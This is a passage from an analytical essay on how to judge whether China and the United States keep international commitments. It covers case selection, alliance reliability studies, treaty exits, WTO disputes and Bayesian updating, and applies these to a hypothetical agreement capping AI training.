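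Some breaches also do far more harm than others. A state that kept fifty agreements on fishing and postal rates but broke one by secretly building an arsenal of biological weapons would have a compliance rate of 98 percent, which should reassure nobody. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement needs to estimate both how likely a breach is and how much damage it could do, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence mainly about the damage.

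The strongest reason is that the chosen cases may be the ones most like the agreement under discussion. In the example above, suppose only eight of the 60 commitments required the state to give up something of military value, and all six breaches were among those eight. The breach rate for commitments of this kind would then be 75 percent, and the critic's list would be a better guide to an AI agreement than the overall average of 10 percent. But if 40 of the commitments were of this kind, the same six breaches would give a rate of only 15 percent. Readers can't tell from a list of breaches which is true, so they also need to see the relevant commitments that the state kept.

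So a critic who thinks only high-stakes commitments matter can fairly ignore the fishing agreements, but not the high-stakes agreements that the state honoured.

### Choosing the list before looking at the outcomes

The best protection against selective citation is to fix the reference set, the full list of commitments to draw cases from, before looking at how any of them turned out. To test the claim that China's arms control record is poor, an analyst would first decide which commitments count. She might include only treaties in force, or also those that China has signed but not ratified, such as the nuclear test ban. She would need rules for political statements and for promises that officials reported but nobody wrote down. She would also decide, before checking what China did, what counts as a breach, how to treat lawful withdrawals and what to do when the parties disagree about a clause.

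The naval treaty shows why analysts should choose a rule for judging compliance before they look at the facts. An analyst who already knows the tonnage of the American carriers can find that the United States broke the treaty by reading the 3,000-ton clause strictly, or that it complied by accepting any interpretation that other governments left unchallenged. Both rules are defensible, so she could choose whichever gave the answer she wanted. Similarly, a rule that counts only ships begun before the treaty expired would exclude *Yamato* but include *Jean Bart*, which France began less than three weeks before the expiry.

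A list compiled for another purpose is particularly useful for checking an advocate's choice of cases, because its author had no stake in the argument. McGuire writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and suggests that China lacks the sense of responsibility the crisis created. Downs and colleagues' list of American arms control agreements since 1945 begins with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which both superpowers signed and which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica. McGuire could fairly answer that this was not a nuclear negotiation, or that neither side much wanted to test bombs there, but a reader without the list might not think to raise the treaty as a counterexample.

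The method is harder to apply to China than to an obscure state, because anyone qualified to draw up the list already knows the famous cases and may unknowingly shape the rules around them. A critic and an optimist could reduce this risk by agreeing on the list and the rules. If they can't agree, they can each apply their own and publish both results, so readers can see how much the verdict depends on the list and rules used.

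They should also avoid checking only some of the commitments to save time. A random sample is fairer than a hand-picked one, but it can easily miss rare breaches. If a state breached six of 60 commitments, a random sample of ten would include none of those breaches 32 percent of the time. For a record of that size, it is better to check all 60.

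## Comparing China's record with that of the United States

Two analysts can agree on every commitment a state made and everything it then did, and still give it very different scores. The gap can be large in research on military alliances. Violations of alliance commitments are hard to hide, so the scores differ mainly because scholars count differently.

### How often allies keep their word

States kept their alliance commitments 74.5 percent of the time, according to Leeds, Long and Mitchell's *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), which counted only what each treaty required. They report that earlier research suggested states should expect their allies to join them in a war only about 25 percent of the time. The best-known of these earlier studies, published by the political scientist Alan Sabrosky in 1980, looked at whether allies fought on the same side once war broke out. Leeds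 and colleagues thought this test was too strict for many treaties, because some apply only to a named enemy or region and many don't require anyone to fight.

In the 1890s, for example, France promised to help Russia if Germany attacked it, or if Austria did so with German support. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, France stayed out. A scholar who checks only whether the ally fought will record a failure, even though the treaty did not require France to help Russia in that war.

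The rate also depends on the period studied. In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states had honoured 50 percent of their commitments. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 but only 22 percent afterwards. Adding recent wars therefore explains only part of the drop from 75 percent, because the rate before 1945 was also below 75. States kept 78 percent of their promises to stay neutral, compared with 41 percent of their promises to defend each other.

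The latest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is higher again. Using updated data and different coding rules, they concluded that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by a war. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, points out that governments plan their defence around the help they expect from allies, so it matters a good deal whether the true rate is 25 or 75 per cent.

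A comparison of the United States and China would have the same problem. The United States has promised to defend dozens of countries, whereas China has one formal defence treaty, with North Korea. If promises of defence are harder to keep than promises of neutrality, a country that makes many of them will probably break more promises than an equally reliable country that makes few.

### Why the tested promises are unusual

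A government planning an attack will prefer a victim whose allies it expects to stay out of the war. Wars therefore test a disproportionate number of weak alliance promises.

Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them the ally would fight 90 percent of the time, and in the other 20 it would fight 20 percent of the time. Across all 100, allies would fight 76 percent of the time. But if attackers can roughly tell which alliances are weak, they might challenge 5 percent of the strong ones and 40 percent of the weak ones. That makes four tests of strong alliances and eight of weak ones, and allies would honour about 43 percent of the twelve. An accurate historical record would therefore make alliances look far less reliable than they are.

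This might explain part of the low rate after 1945, since the strongest Cold War alliances may have discouraged the attacks that would have tested them. It also means a country can get little credit for its most convincing promises, because nobody challenges them.

Countries also face different circumstances. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break alliance commitments. The United States and China are both major powers, but only China is a non-democracy, so the second finding seems to favour the United States. Nieman and Gibler dispute that democracies are more reliable. They argue that a threatening environment makes a country more likely both to become authoritarian and to abandon its allies. Once they account for the environment, democracies are no more reliable than other states.

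Geography may explain some of the reliability that Americans credit to their political system. The United States lies between two oceans and has no hostile neighbour, while China borders four nuclear-armed states. To compare the two governments' reliability rather than their locations, an analyst would have to estimate how each would behave in the other's position.

### Breach, exit and refusal

A state breaches a treaty when it breaks an obligation still in force, and exits when it withdraws under the treaty's own terms. In a hypothetical case, state A joins 40 treaties and breaches six, while state B joins 20, breaches two and lawfully leaves five.

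| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of treaties breached | 15% | 10% |
| Share of treaties no longer performed | 15% | 35% |

State A looks worse on the first line and state B on the second. Neither line includes the treaties that a state declined to join. If 50 treaties were open to both states, A declined 10 of them and B declined 30. A would then be performing 34 of the 50, or 68 percent, and B would be performing 13, or 26 percent. (B might still follow some of the treaties it refused, so this last figure shows how often it accepts and keeps obligations, not how well it behaves.)

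The United States resembles state B in some well-known cases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied, and then used its right to withdraw on six months' notice. It left on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

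China appears nowhere in this record, although American officials gave its missiles as another reason for leaving the INF Treaty. In 2017 the commander of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. A table of INF compliance would therefore show an alleged breach by Russia, an exit by the United States and nothing for China, which built a large arsenal of the missiles the treaty banned. China had every right to build them, but its blank entry is not evidence of restraint, let alone reliability.

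The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which traded limits on Iran's nuclear programme for sanctions relief, is harder to classify because the Obama administration described it as a set of political commitments, not a treaty. The United States stopped taking part in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. One could say that the United States broke its word, since the deal had no withdrawal clause, or that it broke no treaty, since the deal wasn't one. An analyst who counts Xi Jinping's political statements as Chinese promises should also count the deal as an American promise.

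The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, following the withdrawal procedure both times. The agreement legally requires members to set emissions targets and report on them, but not to meet them. A government that disliked climate policy could therefore have stayed in, done very little about emissions and kept a clean legal record. Leaving was more candid, but it makes the American record look worse by any measure that counts exits.

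Treaties that one or both countries have signed or ratified but not fully accepted complicate the comparison further.

| Treaty | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Ratified | Never joined |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Signed, not ratified | Ratified |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Ratified | Signed, not ratified |
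| Convention on discrimination against women | Ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines | Never joined | Never joined |

China has a recorded violation of the law of the sea partly because it accepted an obligation that the United States declined. China had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the Philippines could take it to arbitration over the South China Sea, and in 2016 the tribunal ruled largely against China. No state could bring a similar case under the convention against the United States, which has not ratified it. The United States says it follows most of the convention's rules anyway, and it may be right, but no tribunal can check.

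### Does lawful exit count against a state?

Defenders of withdrawal say that the right to leave was part of the bargain. The other parties read the clause before they signed and could have asked for a stricter one. A state that gives notice is doing what it promised to do if it changed its mind, and its partners get time to adjust, which they would not get if it cheated in secret. Exit clauses may also produce better treaties, because a government that can leave in an emergency may accept stricter limits at the start.

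The partner loses the benefit either way, though. A country that scrapped its missiles or changed its energy policy because it trusted an agreement can't easily undo this when the other side leaves. A withdrawal clause may not reflect much real consent either, since such clauses are common and a negotiator who refused one might get no treaty. A government can also threaten to leave to extract concessions, and the threat is most effective when its partners have already done their part.

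Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different questions. Someone judging a government's honesty should treat breaching a treaty very differently from leaving one. Deciding whether to depend on that government requires knowing how likely it is to stop meeting its commitments for any reason, and how much harm each way of stopping would do.

Whether state A or state B is the safer partner can depend on how much harm a breach does compared with an exit. If a breach does the partner harm *H* and an exit does harm *L*, the expected loss per treaty is 0.15 × *H* with state A and 0.10 × *H* + 0.25 × *L* with state B. State A is therefore safer if a breach does less than five times as much harm as an exit, and state B is safer if it does more. The two harms may be close for a fishing quota, but under a ban on biological weapons, a hidden breach could easily do more than five times as much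 harm as an announced exit.

An agreement to limit AI training could fall on either side of that line. A partner that learned of an exit in advance could restart its own work, while one deceived for a year might never catch up. But six months' notice would help less if the departing state had secretly prepared to resume and its partner had dismantled its own teams. The length of the notice period would matter a great deal.

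### How the two governments grade each other

The United States and China each publish official reports on how well the other keeps its commitments. American law requires the US Trade Representative (USTR) to report to Congress each year on China's compliance with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026), came out in March 2026. Its chapter on the compliance record has about three pages on whether China has adopted market-oriented principles and about two on whether it has followed WTO rules. About fifty pages of specific complaints follow, on subjects including subsidies and potatoes.

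Market principles and WTO rules are different standards. The rules don't forbid a state-led economy as such, although China did promise some market reforms when it joined in 2001. In its announcement of the previous edition, USTR (2025) quoted Katherine Tai, the trade representative under President Biden, criticising China's economic system for running "counter to the norms and principles embodied in the WTO". Finn (2025) reports in *USTR Report Criticizes WTO Compliance by China* that this edition called China's compliance record poor and included its state-led approach among the most pertinent violations. A reader who takes "poor compliance" to mean broken rules will therefore misunderstand at least part of the charge.

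Much of the evidence comes from people with a complaint. The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) describes the latest round, in which a senior American trade official accused Beijing of targeting whole industrial sectors for global dominance. One submission, the *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* (2026) from C4IP, a coalition that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, objects to Chinese courts setting worldwide licence fees for patents that phone makers need to use, including in a 2023 decision against Nokia. Companies hurt by a policy often know most about it, so their complaints are useful for finding violations, but they are poor evidence of how often China keeps its promises because few companies report having no trouble.

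China's Ministry of Commerce began publishing a report on American compliance in 2023, after USTR had already issued more than twenty on China. China Daily's *China issues 2025 report on US WTO compliance* (2025) describes the third edition, which accuses the United States of trade bullying and double standards in industrial policy, and calls on it to drop its "reciprocal tariffs". According to Global Times, the 2024 edition gave an overall assessment followed by specific concerns, much like its American counterpart. It also matched, and perhaps borrowed, the loose American standard. Third World Network quotes its verdict that the United States was departing from "the core values and basic principles of the WTO".

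Some of the Chinese charges go beyond what the United States owed China. The 2024 report faulted "Buy American" policies for conflicting with the principles of the WTO's government procurement agreement, but China hasn't joined that agreement, so the United States had no duty under it to let Chinese firms bid. The American reports have criticized China for still not joining, more than two decades after it promised to work towards doing so.

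The Chinese ministry has one advantage over USTR in documenting violations, because the United States publishes most of what it does. American tariffs and tax credits are in public documents, so much of the argument is about whether they are legal. In China, USTR also has to deal with unpublished instructions and informal pressure, and it complains about how China publishes its trade measures. A longer list of proven American violations could therefore partly reflect greater openness.

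Neither trade report audits its author's own country. That is reasonable for USTR, because Congress asked about China, but it leaves readers without a comparison. Statements about one's own country also tend to be flattering. Global Times' *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, claims that China has fully met its WTO commitments. Much of its evidence is about trade volumes, such as a 23.6 percent rise in imports over the first ten months of 2026. Trade volumes don't show whether a country follows trade rules, since it can import a great deal and still break them.

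The State Department's annual arms control compliance report covers the United States and regularly finds that it has met all its obligations. Exits such as the one from the INF Treaty don't change that finding, because a state has no obligations under a treaty it has lawfully left. The report is more careful than most commentary in separating legal obligations from political commitments. It has repeatedly said that China failed to honour its November 2000 political commitment not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. But much of the report's evidence is secret, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding, including its nuclear testing allegations, rests on an intercepted order or an analyst's guess.

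All three reports are useful as lists of allegations to investigate. Their overall verdicts are much less useful, because each government chose the charges, interpreted the rules and decided whether the evidence was good enough.

### WTO rulings as a common yardstick

A WTO dispute panel is at least a third party, and it applies a written rule to a particular measure. China and the United States have each won and lost cases there. In September 2020 a panel ruled against the tariffs that the first Trump administration had imposed on Chinese goods. In January 2026, according to USTR (2026), another panel ruled for China in a dispute over four American energy tax credits.

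Washington responded to both defeats by criticising the system. In 2020 it called the WTO "completely inadequate" in holding China to account, according to Space War's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020). In 2026 it said the existing rules couldn't deal with Chinese excess capacity. This may well be true, but a government that condemns its rival for breaking the rules and then blames the rules when it loses is applying two standards. It could defend itself consistently by naming which of the inadequate rules China also breaks.

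The number of WTO complaints against a state is a weak guide to its reliability. Other governments have brought roughly three times as many complaints against the United States as against China, partly because the United States has been a member since 1995 and China only since December 2001. Per year of membership, the United States has still faced more than twice as many. The earlier warning about large traders applies here too, and some governments may hesitate to bring cases against China for fear of losing business there.

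Counting how often each country obeys WTO rulings can mislead, because the count omits rulings that a government has kept from becoming binding. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to this body, which has no members. The United States did this with the 2020 tariff ruling, so the case didn't lower its compliance rate. China has joined a substitute appeals system with the European Union and others, which leaves it more exposed to final rulings in disputes with those members.

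A government can also comply only formally, by repealing the measure that the panel condemned but keeping most of its effect, or by delaying the change until it hardly matters. In 2012 a panel found that China had broken some of its commitments on electronic payment services. China announced the following year that it had complied, but no American card network received approval to clear domestic payments in China until American Express did in June 2020. A researcher who relied on China's announcement would have marked the case as closed seven years too early.

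The United States has done much the same. After it lost a case in 2000 over tax breaks for exporters, Congress replaced them with a law that gave exporters similar benefits. The European Union sued again and won, and Congress repealed that law only in 2004, after European retaliation had begun.

A state can gain from breaking WTO rules even if it promptly obeys the ruling against it, because the WTO generally doesn't make the losing state pay for past harm. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in March 2002 and removed them in December 2003, shortly after the final ruling against them. A compliance table would show that the United States obeyed, but not that the tariffs had protected its steelmakers for 21 months.

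Although they cover only trade, rulings are still the fairest part of the comparison, since both countries face the same rules and neither chooses the verdict. To make them more useful, an analyst could record how long each measure lasted, whether a substitute replaced it and whether trade changed afterwards. The analyst would also need to include panel rulings that a government appealed to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

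### When a rival behaves well

Even if the record of both countries were perfectly fair, observers might interpret the same entry differently depending on whose it was. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argues that people attribute the other side's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to its circumstances. He based the argument on crises among the European powers before the First World War, where the question was which states would stand firm. A rival that stood firm could earn a reputation for resolve, but one that backed down seldom earned a reputation for weakness, because its opponents assumed that circumstances had forced it to retreat.

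Mercer was writing about resolve, but his argument extends naturally to treaties. Because a rival's breach is unwelcome, observers would treat it as proof of the rival's character. They would attribute compliance, which is welcome, to a lack of reasons to cheat or a fear of getting caught, so a rival could lose a reputation for reliability but never gain one.

Nuclear testing provides an easy check on whether an analyst judges both countries by the same standard. An American analyst might say that China has refrained from testing since 1996 because it had just finished the tests it needed, and this may be correct. But the United States stopped in 1992 after more than a thousand tests, and then invested heavily in computer simulation. Anyone who discounts Chinese restraint for this reason should discount American restraint by at least as much. Chinese commentators who attribute their own moratorium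 to responsibility and the American one to technical superiority make the same mistake in reverse.

Later research supports part of Mercer's argument. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun used two survey experiments about the Iran nuclear deal to test whether costly signals of good intentions would reassure the American public. The people who changed their minds most were those who had needed reassurance least, so the signals divided Americans. This fits the idea that observers discount a rival's good behaviour, but it suggests that how much they discount it depends on what they already believe. Mercer pays less attention to such differences.

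Other evidence points against him. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), found that states that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. If rivals always blamed a retreat on circumstances, it shouldn't invite further challenges, but these states may have been challenged again because they were still weak. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* also argues that reputation affects how states arrange their alliances with unreliable partners. That study is about how governments choose allies, so it is weaker evidence about how they judge enemies.

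An American analyst is right to give China little credit for keeping a promise that required no sacrifice, but it is a mistake to apply that standard to only one country. A simple precaution is to write down the facts of each case without the countries' names, ask someone else to judge whether the conduct reflects character or circumstances, and then restore the names. Famous cases would be easy to recognise, but the analyst would still have to give a reason that could apply to either country.

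### Comparing the countries issue by issue

Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter made a more even-handed comparison in *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011). They assessed how consistent each country's behaviour had been with international norms in five areas: the use of force, macroeconomic policy, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change and financial regulation. They used the same set of domestic and international factors to explain both countries' levels of consistency.

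This method avoids several of the problems above. It covers conduct even where a country has no treaty obligation, so a government can't improve its score by refusing to sign. Treating the areas separately also makes it harder for good behaviour in one to hide bad behaviour in another. Foot and Walter found that both countries' consistency varied between areas and over time, which makes a single ranking of the two hard to defend. Such a ranking would require deciding how much a violation of financial rules should count relative to an unlawful use of force, and reasonable people will weigh these differently.

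The method also has weaknesses. Norms are vaguer than treaties, so the researcher has more room to decide what a country should have done, and powerful countries helped write many of these norms. Following a norm doesn't necessarily show reliability, since the state may never have promised to follow it. A book from 2011 also can't cover later American withdrawals or today's more powerful China.

Foot and Walter also examined how the two countries influence each other's behavior, which a table with one column per country leaves out. China has waited for the United States to ratify the nuclear test ban before doing so itself. American officials cited Chinese missiles as a reason for leaving the INF Treaty, and in 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones such as China. Some entries in each country's record are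 therefore partly responses to the other's. An analyst who treats them as independent evidence of each country's character will count the same standoff twice.

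## How much a past record should change a forecast

An analyst with a fair list of what a state kept and broke still has to decide how far the list should move her expectations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the state is reliable divided by its probability if the state is not. If reliable and unreliable states would have done the same thing, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however good or bad the conduct looks.

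### A worked example

Suppose there are only two kinds of state. A reliable state keeps shallow pledges with probability 0.98 and deep ones with probability 0.9. An opportunist keeps deep pledges with probability only 0.5, but keeps shallow ones with probability 0.95 because it would gain almost nothing by breaking them. These numbers are invented. The analyst starts out thinking that the state is equally likely to be either kind, and the table shows how different observations would change her view.

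| What she observes | Chance if reliable | Chance if opportunist | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the state is reliable | Probability that it keeps its next deep pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 50% | 70% |
| Ten shallow pledges kept | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 58% | 73% |
| One deep pledge kept in plain view | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 64% | 76% |
| One deep pledge seen broken | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 17% | 57% |
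| No violation found on one deep pledge, when observers detect 20% of breaches | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 52% | 71% |

An opportunist would keep ten promises in a row 60 percent of the time, so such a run is less impressive than it sounds. Nineteen kept shallow pledges would be needed to match one deep pledge that was visibly kept. A broken deep pledge has the largest effect, because reliable states rarely break deep pledges, whereas opportunists often keep them. After one such breach, the analyst would need to see 52 kept shallow pledges to return to even odds, but only three kept deep ones.

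The last row shows how poor detection makes a clean record less informative. A reliable state breaks the pledge 10 percent of the time and observers catch a fifth of breaches, so they find nothing 98 percent of the time. For an opportunist, the figure is 90 percent. A detected breach is still as damning as before, provided observers never make false accusations. If they wrongly accuse even 3 percent of the states that kept their word, an accusation lowers the probability of reliability to 29 percent instead of 17.

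A state's past record changes an analyst's forecast of its next pledge less than it changes her belief about the state's character. Even if she knew for certain which kind of state it was, her forecast could only be 90 percent or 50 percent.

The forecaster's starting point also matters a great deal. Even if they agree completely on how to weigh a visible breach, a sceptic who begins at 20 percent will drop to 5 percent, while an optimist who begins at 80 percent will drop to 44 percent.

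The 58 percent figure for ten shallow pledges comes from multiplying ten ratios together, which is valid only if the cases are independent. Real cases often share a cause. A state may have kept all ten pledges because one friendly government was in office throughout, or because nothing tempted it to break them for a decade. If a single decision settled all ten, they count as one case and the probability rises only to 51 percent. The error is much larger with deep pledges, where ten independent successes would raise the probability to 99.7 percent but ten results of one decision would raise it only to 64 percent. Treating related breaches as independent makes the probability too low. Three independent breaches would push it below 1 percent, but three episodes in one quarrel should leave it at about 17 percent. Ignoring shared causes therefore usually makes an analyst too confident in whichever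 direction the record points.

An opportunist might also keep easy promises on purpose. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) describes a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while little is at stake and exploits it once cheating becomes more valuable. If opportunists following this strategy kept 99 percent of their shallow pledges, a record of ten kept shallow pledges would slightly lower the probability that the state was reliable, to about 47 percent.

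### One reputation or several

The example assumes that a state is either reliable everywhere or opportunistic everywhere, which is almost certainly false. Downs and Jones point out that a state often complies with different agreements at very different rates, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore this. When they were writing, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its UN dues. Officials at each organisation planned around the American behaviour that affected them and cared little whether the United States paid its debts in general.

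Their explanation is that the burden of complying with an agreement rises and falls, and that different events affect different agreements. A recession may push a government to raise tariffs without making a pesticide treaty any harder to keep. Governments also accept a heavier burden to keep an agreement they value highly. So a breach should lower expectations only for agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

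A state that abandons a valuable agreement would therefore abandon a minor one under the same pressure, but a state that abandons a minor agreement might well keep a valuable one. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, an American policy-maker called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that any German official thought the United States might now fail to defend Germany, because it obviously cared more about Germany than about Haiti. By the same reasoning, a state that keeps a minor agreement under heavy pressure would probably keep a more valuable one under the same pressure.

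For an AI agreement, this makes Beijing's opinion of the deal more important than its average compliance rate. China's breaches of minor agreements would be poor evidence if its leaders thought that mutual limits protected them from losing control of AI, but would matter more if they saw the limits as an American tactic for keeping a lead.

Governments sometimes punish misconduct in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. Washington, for example, periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of the country's human rights record. Downs and Jones interpret this as coercion rather than a sign that Washington thought China had a single reputation across all fields. They argue that a government that doubts its partner's word will cut back cooperation where it is itself most exposed, while one that wants to change its partner's behaviour will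 cut back where the partner has most to lose. Washington did not threaten at the same time to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, as it might have done if it had concluded that China broke promises of every kind.

The theory is persuasive, but it relies more on logic and illustration than on measurement. Downs and Jones think trade and security agreements have the widest implications, because recessions and wars affect so many other commitments, but they admit that little is known about which agreements share the same pressures. It would also be hard for officials to keep track of how much every partner values every agreement, as the theory requires.

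### Do governments judge each other by the past?

A more radical view is that governments facing a crisis hardly consider the other side's record. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examines how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. They believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, regardless of which commitments London and Paris had kept. Press's *Calculating Credibility* reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of cases, including the Berlin and Cuban crises. Governments judge a threat by whether the state making it has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so.

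Even if Press is right about how leaders judge threats, leaders may be wrong to judge them that way. Britain and France went to war in 1939, after the balance of power had shifted towards Germany, so a German leader who judged their threats by that balance alone would have been badly mistaken.

Reputation can also matter in a crisis without appearing in its records. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the other side's past conduct to judge what it cares about, and have no need to mention that conduct again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, illustrate this with Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister believed that Britain would not fight because it had made deals over its colonial problems ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. Argentine leaders discussed this before they invaded,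 so a historian who read only the papers from the weeks that followed would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had mattered.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore looked at which countries get challenged in the first place. Their data cover 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats and border violations to full-scale wars. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. They then checked whether others were more likely to start a new dispute with it, allowing for military strength, geography, alliances and how many disputes it usually got into.

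| Past conduct | Later challenges |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year | More than twice as likely as for a country that had not yielded in ten years |
| Yielded last year, counting only challengers who weren't the original opponent | About 60 percent more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year | More than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge |
| Yielded over something else | Much smaller rise in territorial challenges, and not statistically significant |
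| No military victory in ten years | 50 percent more likely than for a country that won last year |

The territorial result fits Downs and Jones well. Giving way over land attracted new claims on a country's land, but giving way over other things mostly didn't. This is evidence that reputation matters, but also that a reputation earned on one issue carries over little to others.

It is debatable whether the study measures reputation at all. In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that it doesn't measure what anyone believed. It shows that the outcome of one dispute helps predict whether there will be another, but a country that is good at winning might be left alone for that reason. The objection has some force, but the link between yielding and later challenges held when each pair of countries was compared only with itself over time.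 Permanent weakness therefore can't be the whole explanation, though temporary weakness could be.

A larger difficulty is that this research concerns resolve, a state's willingness to risk war, rather than treaty compliance. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open whether reputations for honesty or reliability carry over as widely. The closest evidence comes from alliances. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues, 2012) used data from 1816 to 2000 and found that states with a reputation for upholding their agreements were significantly more likely to join future alliances.

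All these studies measure how other governments react to a state's record, not whether the record predicts what the state will do. Those reactions are useful indirect evidence if the governments are well informed, but they may make the same mistakes as everybody else. Argentina's leaders used Britain's record and it misled them. Britain sent a task force and took the Falklands back. Suez was a quarter of a century old by then, and in Rhodesia no foreign army had seized British territory.

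### When evidence carries over to another field

The Argentine mistake suggests checking how closely an old case resembles the new one before using it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Would the state have gained about as much by breaking the old commitment as it would by breaking the new one?
- Was a breach about as easy for outsiders to see?
- Would getting caught have hurt the state about as much?
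- Are the same people making the decisions?
- Is the case recent enough for the state's circumstances to be similar?

The first three points of comparison concern incentives. Two commitments in the same field can differ on all three. For example, a promise to hold talks about missiles would differ on all three from a promise to scrap them.

Studies differ on whether a change of leader weakens the effect of a country's past record. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth asked 1,804 Americans recruited online whether an invented Country A would back down in a dispute. Participants put its chance of standing firm at 80 percent if it had stood firm in earlier crises and 35 percent if it had backed down. When A's leader was described as having complete control of foreign policy, past conduct shifted their estimates by 51 percentage points if the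 same leader had been in charge during those crises, but by only 28 if someone else had. A second experiment, about a realistic confrontation between the United States and Iran, found a similar pattern, but having the same leader made less difference. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, by contrast, found that a change of leader made no detectable difference to how often a country that had backed down faced new challenges.

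The experiments recorded ordinary Americans' guesses about resolve, so they are weak grounds for a precise discount. But they support the sensible idea that a leader's record matters more where the leader has more control. An analyst of China could reasonably give less weight to cases from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, without ignoring them.

Suppose the United States and China were considering a cap on the computing power either could use to train an AI model. The table compares that commitment with the WTO ruling on electronic payments and with China's moratorium on nuclear tests.

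| | Cap on AI training | Payments ruling | Nuclear test moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breach | Possibly a lasting military and economic lead | Protection for one domestic industry | Better warheads |
| Visibility | Low unless inspectors get access | High for published rules, lower for licensing delays | High for large tests, low for very small ones |
| Cost of being caught | The rival abandons its own limits | Limited trade retaliation | Others may resume testing |
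| Decision-makers | Top leaders, security agencies and AI companies | Mostly financial and trade regulators | Top leaders and the military |
| Period | Late 2020s | 2012 to 2020 | 1996 to the present |

The payments ruling is a poor match for the AI cap on almost every point of comparison, so China's long delay in letting American card networks operate is weak evidence that it would secretly train a forbidden model. But if the AI agreement required Chinese officials to issue permits to foreign inspectors, the delay could be rather good evidence of how they would handle those permits, because China announced compliance with the ruling and then held up licences.

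The test moratorium is a much closer match on gain, penalties and decision-makers, although the state never had to stop private companies from testing warheads. It is a poor match on visibility, because a full-sized explosion is far easier to detect than a training run in an ordinary-looking data centre. Very small tests are more like training runs in this respect, but the record contains the least information about them.

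An analyst can build this judgment into the arithmetic by estimating the chance that one disposition governs both fields. Suppose she chooses 30 percent for trade and AI, and 70 percent for arms control and AI. If the fields are unrelated, an old case leaves her estimate of the state's reliability on AI at 50 percent. If they are related, seeing one deep pledge broken lowers it to 17 percent. Weighting the two estimates by those chances gives 40 percent after a breach in trade and 27 percent after a breach in arms control. If she saw a deep pledge kept instead, the result would be 54 percent for trade and 60 percent for arms control. She can't calculate the 30 and 70 percent, but stating them lets a critic see exactly where he disagrees.

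### What makes a case informative

A single case can still justify a large change in a forecast if the commitment was deep, a breach would have been visible, the state had a real incentive to break its word, and the events were recent.

The depth of a commitment is easy to confuse with the temptation to break it. Temptation can change while the commitment stays the same, so the years that matter in a compliance record are those in which something changed, such as a war, a shortage or a new weapon that the commitment restricted.

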